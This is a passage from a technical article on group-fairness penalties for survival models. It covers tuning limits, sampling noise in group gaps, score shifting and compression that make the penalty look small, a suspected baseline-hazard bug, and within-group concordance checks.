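| 1 | 0.722 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.712 | 0.195 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.690 | 0.240 | 0.002 |

The lowest acceptable concordance index is 0.95 × 0.740, or 0.703, so the rule selects λ = 3.

The limit applies only to the validation data, so the loss on test data can exceed it. On SUPPORT, Keya and colleagues' group-penalised neural network had a test concordance index of 0.691, against 0.738 without the penalty, a loss of 6.3 percent. The loss on the training data was 3.9 percent. Their linear model with the individual penalty lost 11 percent on the COMPAS test set. Such overshoots are to be expected, because the model with the smallest gap is often the one closest to the limit, and it may have stayed within the limit by luck. A developer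 who cannot accept a loss above 5 percent should use a stricter limit on the validation data, perhaps 3 percent.

A 5 percent fall in the concordance index also removes more than 5 percent of a model's advantage over guessing, because guessing scores 0.5. A model that scores 0.738 may fall to 0.701, which loses 16 percent of that advantage. For a model that scores 0.603, like Hu and Chen's Cox model on SUPPORT, the same rule allows a loss of 29 percent. Setting the limit as a share of the advantage would treat strong and weak models alike.

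There is also no good reason to use up the whole allowance. In the table, moving from λ = 1 to λ = 3 narrows the gap by another 0.015, and whether that justifies the loss of accuracy depends on the decision the model supports. Keya and colleagues say that the balance depends on the stakeholders.

### Adding a limit on probability errors

A rule based only on ranking cannot detect damage to the predicted probabilities. Keya and colleagues' group-penalised network for FLC met their ranking rule, with a test concordance index of 0.807 against 0.810 for the ordinary network, but its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.738 against 0.225. Ignoring censoring, a model that predicted certain death for everyone would score about 0.72, because 72 percent of these people survived. The Brier score was just as bad on the training data, so checking it before the final test would almost certainly have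 revealed the problem.

The simplest remedy is to limit the Brier score as well. If the Brier score in the table may rise by at most 5 percent, to 0.1785, λ = 3 is ruled out and the choice is λ = 1. Do and colleagues used a 5 percent limit on the Brier score in place of the concordance limit. But a percentage limit on the Brier score has the same weakness as one on the concordance index. If predicting the average risk for everyone would score 0.200, the ordinary model improves on that by only 0.030, and a 5 percent rise, or 0.0085, removes 28 percent of the improvement.

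A limit on calibration error within each group is stricter, and the smallest gap it allows can be calculated in advance. If two groups' base rates differ by d and neither group's average prediction may be wrong by more than c, the gap between their average predictions can't shrink below d − 2c. With base rates 10 points apart and a limit of 3 points, the gap must be at least 4 points. If a developer finds that unacceptable, the disagreement is about the aim and can't be resolved by choosing a different λ.

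### The measure used for tuning

Hu and Chen applied the 5 percent rule twice, once to choose the model with the lowest concordance imparity (the accuracy gap between groups) and once to choose the model with the lowest censoring-based term. The table gives test results for Cox models with the penalty on partial hazards and DeepHit models with the censoring-based term.

| Model and data | Concordance, tuned on imparity | Concordance, tuned on censoring term | Imparity (%), tuned on imparity | Imparity (%), tuned on censoring term |
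|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, FLC by age | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Cox, SEER by race | 0.695 | 0.695 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| DeepHit, FLC by age | 0.783 | 0.745 | 1.23 | 2.11 |
| DeepHit, SEER by race | 0.713 | 0.699 | 3.13 | 1.68 |

The second Cox row is the same under both rules, but in the other rows the models selected depended on the measure. DeepHit on FLC lost 1 percent of its concordance index with one measure and 6 percent with the other. Two papers can therefore report quite different losses in performance for the same penalty.

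In the last row, tuning on imparity unexpectedly gave the higher imparity on the test set. Imparity is the difference between two accuracy estimates, one of them here from a small group, so its validation value is probably too noisy to guide tuning reliably. Even so, the natural choice is to tune on the quantity that matters. Do and colleagues found that the best test result on a measure usually came from tuning on that same measure. For a group penalty, the quantity that matters is the gap in average predictions, which neither of Hu and Chen's measures captures.

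### Gaps that arise by chance

Two groups with identical true averages will almost never have identical sample averages, and taking the absolute value turns every chance difference into a positive gap. If scores have standard deviation σ, and the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the standard error of the difference is

SE = σ · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

and the expected absolute difference is √(2/π) · SE, or about 0.80 · SE. With σ = 0.2 and 16 people in each group, the standard error is 0.071 and the expected gap is 0.056.

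| People per group | Expected gap if the true gap is zero | 95% of chance differences lie within | True gap a test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | ±0.139 | 0.198 |
| 64 | 0.028 | ±0.069 | 0.099 |
| 256 | 0.014 | ±0.035 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | ±0.017 | 0.025 |

With 256 people per group in the validation set, a gap of 0.010 is already smaller than the average gap that chance alone produces. Searching the grid for a still smaller gap mostly selects for chance variation, so the smaller λ is the better choice.

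### Why group penalties need large batches

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, but Keya and colleagues computed the group penalty on the whole training set at every step. In a batch with 16 people from each group, the penalty averages 0.28σ even when the groups have the same true average, where σ is the standard deviation of predictions within each group. The direction of this chance gap changes from batch to batch, so the penalty's effects on the group averages roughly cancel, but it consistently pushes σ down because making everyone's predictions more alike reduces the expected penalty in every batch. A group penalty on small batches therefore works partly as a penalty on any difference between individuals, which reduces accuracy without bringing the groups closer together. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves more generally that an unfairness penalty computed from a sample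 is a biased estimate of the true one, and warns that its gradients are likely to be biased too.

The batch size needed depends on the size of the smallest group. In a classification experiment in *fairret* (2023), the average penalty over batches of about 1,024 people closely matched the penalty computed on all 39,133. With smaller batches, the average differed more from the full-data value, and very small batches lacked some groups altogether. The paper's other experiments use batches of 4,096 to be safe. Keya and colleagues' training sets were not much larger than 4,096, so using full batches took little extra computation.

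Some penalties are designed for small batches. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) presents one that performed nearly as well with batches of four as with the full batch. With batches of one, three competing methods could not beat a naive baseline. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports a similar pattern on census data with an under-represented minority, where most competing methods did worse as batches shrank. These experiments used classifiers, and nobody seems to have tried such estimators on a survival penalty.

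Large batches also help with the Cox loss, because a small batch contains only some of the people still at risk at each event. Do and colleagues note that this biases the gradient, which is one reason they use the full likelihood. If a dataset is too large for full batches, a developer can draw a separate large batch for the penalty, with equal numbers from each group, and weight the groups by their true shares when computing the population average.

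### Small and intersecting groups

Full batches do not remove the sampling error in the training data, and the gap this error creates between the highest and lowest group averages grows with the number of groups. With σ = 0.2 and 90 people per group, about the size of the non-White subgroups in the SUPPORT test set, two groups with the same true average differ by 0.024 on average. With eight such groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages is 0.060, and it is still 0.034 with 280 people in each group. A penalty on the most extreme subgroups will push the model to reduce this gap even though it comes only from sampling error.

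Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common summaries of differences in accuracy between groups, including the largest deviation from the average, overstate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. The same algebra applies to average predictions. In the Adult census data, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

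For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

expected variance of the observed averages = variance of the true averages + average squared standard error

Subtracting the last term, the average squared standard error, corrects the estimate of the variance between groups. Suppose four subgroups have average predictions of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, each with a standard error of 0.05. The observed variance is 0.00267 and the average squared standard error is 0.00250, which leaves 0.00017. The standard deviation between groups falls from 0.052 to 0.013, so nearly all of the observed spread could be noise.

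The bootstrap, which recomputes a measure on many random resamples of the data, does not solve this on its own. Resampling adds noise to that already in the estimates, so intervals for these summaries tend to be too high and often miss the true value. Lum and colleagues therefore correct for both sources of noise. On the Adult data, differences between groups were significant under the usual measures but not under the corrected one.

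Another approach is to make estimates for small groups with a model that also uses data from larger ones. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), which Keya and colleagues cite for their use of full batches, compares four such models. In a hierarchical model, the estimate for non-White women over 65 depends partly on data from those women and partly on what would be expected given their age, sex and race. This reduces noise but can hide a subgroup that really is unusual.

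### Confidence intervals for the gap

If both groups are reasonably large, the developer should report the signed difference ± 1.96 · SE, with the SE calculated from each group's own standard deviation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) derives similar intervals for differences in the rate of positive decisions. For small intersecting groups, it uses Bayesian intervals instead, which approach the ordinary ones as the data grow. The method is based on counts of decisions, so on a waiting list it would be better suited to comparing the share of each group above a cut-off than to comparing average risk.

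An interval that includes zero is not evidence of parity, because the groups may be too small for a test to detect a difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this the "no-power zone". The table of chance gaps shows that a true difference of 0.1 could easily go undetected with 16 people per group. A claim that the gap is below some tolerance is justified only if the whole interval lies within that tolerance. With 256 people per group and an observed gap of 0.010, the interval runs from about −0.025 to 0.045, which supports a claim that the gap is under 0.05 but not that it is under 0.03.

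To check whether the penalty reduced the gap between groups, the developer can bootstrap the test set and compute the gap for the penalised and unpenalised models on each resample. This is more precise than comparing two separate confidence intervals because both models share much of the sampling error. The bootstrap also works for measures without a simple standard error. *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) uses it to compare calibration scores between groups.

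### Where to divide people by age

Age has no natural groups. The cut at 65 in the experiments above is one choice among many, and Hu and Chen remark that the best one may not be obvious. Suppose a model predicts the following risks for four age bands of equal size, and a flexible model then closes the gap between people under and over 70 by shifting each side by the same amount:

| Age | Original risk | After the shift |
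|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 5% | 16.25% |
| 60–69 | 10% | 21.25% |
| 70–79 | 20% | 8.75% |
| 80 and over | 40% | 28.75% |

Both sides now average 18.75 percent, but people in their seventies have a lower predicted risk than people in their fifties. A linear model with a single coefficient for age could not produce this reversal, but a neural network or any model with age group as a feature could.

The original gap also depends on where the groups are divided, and is 18.3 points with a cut at age 60, 22.5 at 70 and 28.3 at 80. Cut-offs should therefore come from the law or the decision at hand, and the developer should fix them before seeing any results. Plotting average predictions against age in narrow bands will show a jump at the cut-off. Using more bands in the penalty makes such jumps smaller but leaves fewer people in each band.

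### When the sensitive attribute is missing

People whose attribute is unknown can stay in the survival loss and be left out of only the group averages. This works if they resemble the known members of their groups. Treating "unknown" as a separate group is usually a mistake, because the penalty pulls the average for a mixture of people towards the population average for no reason.

Some analysts estimate the missing attribute instead. A common US method uses surnames and addresses to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each of six racial or ethnic groups. Analysts then weight people by those probabilities. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines the error this introduces, which depends on how strongly the outcome is related to true group membership among people with the same estimated probability.

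The error can be large. Suppose half the people have an 80 percent probability of belonging to group A and half have a 20 percent probability, and these probabilities are accurate. Members of A have an average predicted risk of 30 percent and everyone else 20 percent, whatever their estimated probability. The average prediction is then 28 percent in the first half and 22 percent in the second. The weighted averages are 26.8 percent for group A and 23.2 percent for the rest, so the estimated gap is 3.6 points when the true gap is 10. If members of A had a higher average risk overall but a lower one than other people with the same estimated probability, the method would overstate the gap. *De-Biasing the Bias* derives a bound on the error from assumptions about how strongly group membership and predicted risk are related among people with the same estimated probability. In its simulations,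 fairly modest assumptions were enough for the bound to contain the true error. A developer who has only estimated groups can use such a bound to report a range for the gap.

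## Checking whether a small penalty value means a small group difference

A group penalty of 0.001 can reflect a large group difference if the partial hazards are also small. If they average around 0.002, a deviation of 0.001 is about half the average. Training can lower the penalty by making all the partial hazards smaller or more alike, and neither change necessarily alters the order of people on a waiting list.

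### Lowering every score by the same amount

Adding a constant c to every log-risk score multiplies every partial hazard by e^c. The partial likelihood uses each person's share of the total partial hazard at an event, so the factor cancels:

exp(f(xᵢ) + c) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ) + c) = exp(f(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ))

The group penalty is a difference between averages, so there the factor remains:

F(f + c) = e^c · F(f)

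In the four-person example, the partial hazards were 2.0 and 1.0 in group A and 0.8 and 0.2 in group B. Setting c = −2.303 divides them all by 10. The group averages fall from 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.15 and 0.05, which cuts the penalty from 0.5 to 0.05. The negative log partial likelihood stays at 1.792. Group A's average is still three times group B's, so the log ratio stays at 1.099.

If a model can add any constant c to its scores, its objective is L(f) + λ · e^c · F(f), and lowering c brings the second term as close to zero as we like without affecting the first. The objective can therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum of the unpenalised loss for any λ. Making λ ten times larger doesn't help, because lowering c by another 2.303 cancels the increase.

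The slopes calculated earlier for the four people agree with this. The slopes of the loss add up to zero, as do those of the log-ratio penalty, so neither moves the constant. The slopes of the group penalty add up to 0.50, so gradient descent keeps lowering the constant.

In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the other parameters change too. With plain gradient descent and a step size of η, changes in the constant alone would reduce a penalty of F to about F/(1 + ηλFn) after n steps. If F is 3, λ is 1 and η is 0.01, the penalty falls to about 0.19 after 500 steps. Keya and colleagues, and Hu and Chen, also trained their group-penalised networks for 500 steps, but they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, so their constants would have changed at a different rate.

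### Which models can shift their scores

A linear Cox model normally has no intercept. If the developer also centres each feature so that its average is zero, the average log-risk score is always zero, so the scores cannot shift as a whole.

A neural network with an output bias can shift all its scores by changing that bias. Removing the output bias may not prevent this if the hidden layers have biases, because a hidden unit that gives nearly the same value for everyone can also shift the scores. The networks of Keya and colleagues include intercept terms.

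A linear model can also have a free constant if it uses full one-hot coding, with a 0/1 column for every category. Suppose there is one column for men and one for women. The two columns add up to 1 for each person, so adding c to both coefficients adds c to every score. Dropping one column prevents this.

Uncentred features can have nearly the same effect. If one feature is the calendar year, lowering its coefficient by 0.001 lowers everyone's score by about 2, but changes the score difference between people enrolled in 1995 and 2003 by only 0.008. An ordinary penalty on large coefficients limits the drift in scores if it also covers any bias terms.

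### Compressing the scores

Halving a linear Cox model's coefficients, as in the earlier example, shrinks the penalty without changing anyone's rank. Hu and Chen warn that multiplying the coefficients by any positive number below 1 makes such a model look fairer on both the group and individual measures. They add that accuracy measures based on survival probabilities, such as the Brier score, would change.

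The table shows how several measures respond in the four-person example. The survival probabilities use a baseline hazard re-estimated after each change.

| Measure | Original scores | Partial hazards divided by 10 | Log-risk scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log partial likelihood | 1.792 | 1.792 | 2.309 |
| Concordance index | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Group penalty | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.268 |
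| Group penalty / population average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.286 |
| Log ratio | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.587 |
| Largest deviation in survival at time 2 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| Gap in average log-risk score / standard deviation | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |

Compression worsens the fit, so λ limits how far it goes. It also moves predicted probabilities closer together, which could matter for a budget forecast. But a programme that invites people in order of risk, as Maryland's does for most of its invitations, would invite the same people before and after compression.

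The log ratio detects a shift but not compression. To check for compression, a developer can fit a new Cox model on validation data with the log-risk score as its only feature. Its coefficient, b, is the number by which the scores must be multiplied to fit the data best. If b is about 1 for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the penalised one, the penalised model's scores are too close together. In the four-person example, b is about 3 for the original scores and 6 for the halved ones, and multiplying each set by its b gives the same scores.

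After this rescaling, the developer can compare the two models' log ratios. If they are about equal, the penalty reduced the gap only by compressing the scores. If the penalised model still has a much smaller log ratio, the penalty changed how the groups compare.

### Small deviations in neural networks

Keya and colleagues report both the deviation and the log ratio for their neural networks, so we can see whether the two fell together.

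| Data | Penalty in training | Concordance index | Log partial likelihood | Deviation | Log ratio | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 0.666 | −7.078 | 0.291 | 0.866 | 0.187 |
| | Group | 0.661 | −7.100 | 0.001 | 1.459 | 0.192 |
| | Log-ratio | 0.641 | −7.157 | 0.011 | 0.102 | 0.179 |
| | Individual | 0.650 | −7.138 | 0.001 | 0.854 | 0.195 |
| FLC | None | 0.810 | −6.346 | 0.026 | 2.527 | 0.225 |
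| | Group | 0.807 | −6.370 | 0.001 | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| | Log-ratio | 0.792 | −6.617 | 0.246 | 0.749 | 0.206 |
| | Individual | 0.807 | −6.382 | 0.002 | 1.357 | 0.255 |
| SUPPORT | None | 0.738 | −6.705 | 0.037 | 0.205 | 0.235 |
| | Group | 0.691 | −6.719 | 0.004 | 1.010 | 0.234 |
| | Log-ratio | 0.708 | −6.763 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.250 |
| | Individual | 0.721 | −6.681 | 0.001 | 0.961 | 0.255 |

The scale problem occurs even in models trained without a penalty. On FLC, the deviation is 0.026 for the ordinary network and 3.003 for the ordinary linear model, yet the two rank people about equally well and their log ratios are 2.53 and 2.83. The network's log ratio means that one subgroup's average partial hazard is more than 12 times another's. The group-penalised linear model has a much lower log ratio, 0.75, but its deviation is 0.288, so the network looks fairer when judged by deviation.

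On COMPAS, the group penalty cut the deviation by more than 99 percent, but the log ratio rose from 0.866 to 1.459, which means the highest subgroup average went from 2.4 times the lowest to 4.3 times. On SUPPORT, the deviation fell by 90 percent, but the ratio rose from 1.2 to 2.7.

These results don't prove that the penalised gap remained, because the two measures cover different groups. On COMPAS, the penalty compares races, while the log ratio compares four subgroups defined by race and sex. The network could have equalised the averages for the two races while the gap between men and women grew. But the same penalty reduced the linear model's log ratio to 0.242, so removing the racial gap does not require a large difference between the sexes. A log ratio for race alone would show whether the racial gap remained. A shift alone cannot explain the results either, because it would have left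 the log ratio at 0.866.

The FLC result is harder to interpret because it isn't clear how the network brought the subgroup averages so much closer together with almost no loss of fit. The group penalty reduced the log ratio from 2.53 to 0.71, so the network did more than shift its scores, but the log partial likelihood fell by only 0.02. In the linear model, reaching a similar log ratio lowered the log partial likelihood by 0.42.

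With the log-ratio penalty, the FLC network's deviation increased from 0.026 to 0.246, even though its log ratio fell to 0.75. Keya and colleagues write that all their penalised models did better than the ordinary ones on all three of their fairness measures, but their results show the penalised networks doing worse in 6 of 27 comparisons.

The third measure, the individual penalty, can reach exactly zero if the scores shift far enough, because it ignores small differences in partial hazards. With the scale factor of 0.01, a difference of up to 0.03 adds no penalty if two people's features are 3 units apart. Partial hazards of 2.0 and 0.2 differ by 1.8, well over that limit, but dividing both by 100 reduces the difference to 0.018. The group-penalised networks for COMPAS and FLC both score zero on this measure.

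Hu and Chen found a similar effect with the censoring-based measures, which also leave out small differences. Some of their own Cox models scored exactly zero when the factor was 0.01, but not when it was smaller.

Keya and colleagues' tuning rule probably made such results more likely, because it limited the loss in concordance, and a shift reduces the deviation without lowering concordance.

### The rise in the Brier score

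The very poor Brier scores on FLC, 0.738 for Keya and colleagues and 0.419 for Hu and Chen, came from group-penalised neural networks with age as the attribute. Neither team found a comparable rise on its other datasets. Hu and Chen's score on FLC fell to 0.158 when they used sex as the attribute.

A shift in the scores is consistent with part of this pattern. The penalty acts most strongly on the constant when the gap is large, as it is between age groups in FLC. The log-ratio penalty does not act on the constant, and the Brier score improved with it in both studies.

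But a shift alone cannot change survival probabilities if the baseline hazard is re-estimated correctly. The usual method, the Breslow estimator, adds one term to the cumulative baseline hazard at each event:

1 / (total partial hazard of everyone still at risk)

In the four-person example, the baseline terms are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.83. Dividing all the partial hazards by 10 raises these terms to 2.5, 5.0 and 8.3. Each person's cumulative hazard stays the same, because it is the baseline multiplied by their partial hazard.

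An outdated baseline would not explain the scores either. Combined with much smaller partial hazards, it would give everyone a predicted risk of death close to zero. Since 28 percent of the people in FLC died, those predictions would give a Brier score of about 0.28, ignoring censoring. The reported scores are much worse, so the faulty models must have predicted far too many deaths.

A correct Breslow baseline also limits how many deaths a model can predict. In the training data, everyone's cumulative hazards at the end of their own follow-up always add up to the number of events. In the four-person example, the values are 0.50, 0.60, 1.58 and 0.32, which add up to 3. In FLC, the average would be 0.28 per person, so the model could not predict near-certain death for most of the survivors. Ignoring censoring, this limits the Brier score on the training data to about 0.39, but Keya and colleagues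 report 0.745.

The most likely explanation is therefore a mismatch between the scores used to estimate the baseline and those used for prediction. For example, code might estimate the baseline from shifted scores, then centre the scores before predicting. The baseline would be much too large, and almost everyone would appear certain to die, although their order by predicted risk would stay the same.

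A fault that occurs only in some runs would also fit the wide spread of Hu and Chen's ten Brier scores. Five scores near 0.17 and five near 0.67 would give roughly the mean and standard deviation they report.

This explanation is still a guess. The COMPAS network has an equally small deviation but a normal Brier score, so small partial hazards may not be enough to cause the fault. Keya and colleagues do not describe in their main text how they estimated the baseline. Both teams link to their code. Anyone reusing it should check that the baseline and the predictions come from the same scores, with dropout (which randomly switches off network units during training) turned off for both. A quick way to find such errors is to compare the total cumulative hazard on the training data with the number of events.

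### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Even if the average predicted risks are equal, decisions based on the scores may differ between groups. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted risk of 0.10, while half of another group have a risk of 0.01 and the other half 0.19. Both averages are 0.10, so the group penalty is zero. A programme that accepts people with a risk above 0.15 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second. With a threshold of 0.05, it accepts everyone from the first group and half of the second.

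Two groups with the same average predicted risk can have very different selection rates. If a group's average risk is m, the share of its members at or above a threshold t can be as large as m/t. With an average of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.15, the share could be two-thirds in one group and zero in the other.

Less extreme distributions can also produce large group differences among the people with the highest predicted risk. Suppose log-risk scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second, and both groups have an average partial hazard of 1. About 0.7 percent of the first group and 5.5 percent of the second have a partial hazard above 3. If a programme can help only people above that level, it accepts people from the second group at almost eight times the rate of the first.

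Because averages of partial hazards depend heavily on the highest values, training can also close a gap by changing the predictions for very few people. For example, if 98 people in a group of 100 have a partial hazard of 1 and the other two have 51, the group's average is 2. If everyone in the other group has a partial hazard of 1, lowering the two highest values to 1 closes the gap, but those two people are no longer ranked as the highest risk. This worsens the survival objective if their risk really is high, but only slightly in a large dataset.

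### Repairing the penalty

The simplest repair is to fix the level of the scores. Dividing each partial hazard by the population average before computing the penalty removes the benefit of a shift:

F = maxₐ | m(a) / m − 1 |

This works for neural networks as well as linear models, but the gradient must also pass through m. If the code treats m as a fixed number, the penalty will still push the constant down.

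The log-ratio penalty already has this property and works for a single attribute too. In Keya and colleagues' networks, it reduced the log ratio by 88 percent on COMPAS, 70 percent on FLC and 57 percent on SUPPORT, while the concordance index fell by 2 to 4 percent. Hu and Chen found a larger drop in the concordance index on SEER, from 0.710 for the ordinary network to 0.654 for the log-ratio-penalised one. Reducing relative differences between groups can therefore lower accuracy more than the group penalty's results suggest.

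A penalty on survival probabilities is also unaffected by a shift, provided the code re-estimates the baseline at every step and the gradient passes through it. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate the averages as they can with partial hazards.

None of these repairs prevents compression. A developer can stop compression from lowering the penalty by dividing the gap in average log-risk scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, as in the last row of the earlier table. The model could then lower the penalty by spreading scores out within groups, but the survival objective discourages spreading them further than the data support.

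If a score determines who gets a place, the most direct repair is to compare the shares of each group above a cut-off. Counting people gives no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the count the same. A smooth approximation gives each person a value between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x) − c) / h))

c is now the cut-off, and h sets how gradually the value rises around it. The average of these values in a group approximates the share of the group scoring above c. If a programme can accept one person in ten, c should be the 90th percentile of the current scores. If h is also a fixed fraction of their standard deviation, perhaps a tenth, shifting or compressing all the scores doesn't change the penalty. If h is too small, the penalty affects training only through people very close to the cut-off. If h is too large, the penalty behaves more like one on average log-risk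 scores.

When the cut-off may change, the developer can average the penalty over several cut-offs or compare the whole distributions. To compare distributions, the developer can, for example, match people at the same percentile of their own groups and average the absolute differences in predicted risk. In the example with equal averages of 0.10, every matched pair differs by 0.09, so this penalty is 0.09 while the group penalty is zero. The matched penalty is also stricter than the mutual-information penalty, which compares only the groups' average survival curves.

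The largest difference in selection rates at any cut-off is easy to interpret, so it suits the final check. It is 0.50 in the same example. Because it is a maximum, it is rarely zero in a sample, even when the two groups have identical distributions. With 256 people in each group, it would then be about 0.08 on average, so a developer should compare the result with the values obtained by randomly reshuffling the group labels.

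## Checking accuracy, calibration and decisions within each group

A model can have a small gap in average predictions between groups and still make serious errors about the people in either group. To find these errors, a developer should first check how well the model ranks the members of each group, which requires only scores and outcomes. The developer should then choose a date and check how accurate the predicted probabilities are for each group at that date. The final check is how decisions based on those probabilities and the threshold in use affect each group.

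### Ranking accuracy

Zhang and Weiss define concordance imparity as the largest accuracy gap between groups. A group's accuracy is the share of its members' comparable pairs that the model orders correctly. Each member is compared with everyone else in the dataset, including people in other groups.

Pairs that cross groups count towards both groups' accuracy, so the measure can hide poor ranking within a minority. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and the model correctly orders 55 percent of the pairs within it, little better than guessing, and 75 percent of all other pairs. About nine in ten of the minority's comparisons are with people outside it, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 75, or 73 percent. The majority's accuracy is 75 percent, so the imparity is only 2 points. A developer should therefore also compute an ordinary concordance index within each group.

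For a continuous attribute such as age, Zhang and Weiss's procedure chooses the cut-off using a criterion that rewards a large difference in survival and low imparity. This favours cut-offs at which the model looks good, which is another reason to fix cut-offs in advance.

Imparity also hides the direction of errors between groups. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose a separate group-conditional concordance index for each ordered pair of groups:

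xCI(a, b) = P(the person from a has the higher score, given that the person from a had the event first)

If a and b are the same group, xCI(a, b) is the ordinary concordance index within that group. If they differ, xCI(a, b) and xCI(b, a) measure accuracy separately according to which group's member has the event first. The overall concordance index is an average of these values, weighted by the number of comparable pairs. When members of one group usually have the event first, pairs in the opposite order are rare, and a model can misrank most of them with little effect on the overall index.

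The earlier four-person Cox example shows how the measures differ. A1 had the event at time 1, B1 at time 2 and A2 at time 3, while B2 was still event-free at time 4. Their partial hazards were 2.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, in that order. The table shows what happens if we halve group A's partial hazards, or divide them by three, which gives both groups the same average.

| Measure | Original | Group A halved | Group A divided by 3 |
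|---|---|---|---|
| Average partial hazard, A and B | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Concordance index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Concordance imparity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xCI within each group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| xCI(A, B) | 3 of 3 pairs | 3 of 3 pairs | 2 of 3 pairs |
| xCI(B, A) | 0 of 1 pair | 1 of 1 pair | 1 of 1 pair |

The original model's only mistake is to rank A2 above B1, which puts a member of group A too high. With equal averages, the only mistake is to rank B1 above A1. The concordance index and the imparity are the same in both cases, and only the two cross-group values show that the error now favours the other group. Raising one group's scores improves cross-group accuracy in one direction, worsens it in the other and leaves ranking within groups unchanged. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off under a log-normal model of event times.

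They applied the index to data from the FLC study, to three combined heart-disease cohorts used to predict stroke, and to data from about 20,000 US patients used to test PREVENT, the American Heart Association's cardiovascular risk equations.

| Model | Groups a and b | Within a | Within b | xCI(a, b) | xCI(b, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, Cox | Men, women | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 |
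| FLC, Cox without sex | Men, women | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| Stroke, Cox | Black, White | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease | Men, women | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

In FLC, when a woman died before a man, the Cox model gave her the higher score only 43 percent of the time. Dropping sex as a feature removed nearly all of the asymmetry. It came back when Wang and colleagues altered two blood measurements for every woman, so that these features carried information about sex. The model without sex then scored 0.775 in one direction and 0.465 in the other. (Both versions rank people within each sex much less well than other Cox models rank the FLC population, so they probably leave out age.)

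Even a perfectly calibrated model can produce such asymmetries, which Wang and colleagues read as unfair to the group that the model more often ranks too low. Suppose half of group a have a 40 percent risk and half a 20 percent risk, while in group b the risks are 30 and 10 percent, and the model predicts exactly these risks. When someone from group a has the event and someone from group b does not, the model ranks the person with the event higher 85 percent of the time. With the groups reversed, it does so only 43 percent of the time.

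Reducing this asymmetry would mean predicting the wrong risk for some people. The FLC result may be an example, since Do, Chang and colleagues found that a model that left out sex as a predictor overstated women's risk in the same data. A difference between the two directions is therefore a reason to check calibration, but does not by itself justify a penalty.

### Which measures detect a known bias

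Sonabend and colleagues tested eight survival measures by picking a disadvantaged group in each of 29 published datasets and making the data about that group progressively worse. One method shuffled the features of up to 90 percent of the group's members, which imitates measurement error. The other removed more and more of its members. They then fitted a random survival forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and recorded the difference in each measure between the disadvantaged group and the other group. A measure passed if this difference grew reliably as the damage increased.

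| Measure | Slope, shuffled features | Slope, removed members | Detected both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's concordance index | 0.129 | 0.083 | Yes |
| Uno's concordance index | 0.124 | 0.078 | Yes |
| Brier score, reweighted for censoring | 0.078 | 0.066 | Yes |
| Log loss, reweighted for censoring | 0.063 | 0.058 | Yes |
| Predicted against observed number of events | 0.011 | 0.197 | Yes, but weakly for shuffling |
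| Censored log-likelihood | 0.009 | 0.088 | No |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.001 | 0.083 | No |
| D-calibration | 0.487 | 0.646 | No |

The slope is the expected increase in the group difference, in each measure's own units, if the damage went from none to complete. D-calibration tests whether the predicted survival probabilities at people's event times are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It had the largest slopes, but they were not statistically significant.

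Concordance did best, as we would expect, because it measures ranking and both methods leave the model with less information for ranking one group. A parity penalty can instead make predictions too high for one group and too low for another without changing the order within each group. Sonabend and colleagues did not simulate this. For a penalised model, the comparison of predicted and observed events in each group is probably more informative than we would infer from its modest slope for shuffled features.

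### Equal averages and equal accuracy

If equal average predictions led to equal accuracy, a group penalty would reduce concordance imparity. Hu and Chen tested this most directly. They held out 20 percent of each dataset for testing and split the rest into training and validation sets in ten different ways. The table gives imparity for linear Cox models under both of their tuning rules, with standard deviations over the ten repeats in brackets.

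| Data and attribute | No penalty (%) | Group penalty, tuned on imparity (%) | Group penalty, tuned on censoring term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, age | 0.54 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.30) | 0.54 (0.39) |
| SUPPORT, gender | 1.43 (0.07) | 1.42 (0.06) | 1.44 (0.07) |
| SEER, race | 2.52 (0.04) | 2.87 (0.53) | 2.87 (0.53) |

The only improvement is in FLC, and it disappears under the other tuning rule. Even the starting value there, half a percentage point, is probably smaller than the sampling error in a test set with about 430 deaths. The neural-network versions, tuned on imparity, also changed little, with imparity going from 0.29 to 0.25 percent on FLC, from 1.62 to 1.65 on SUPPORT and from 2.60 to 2.59 on SEER.

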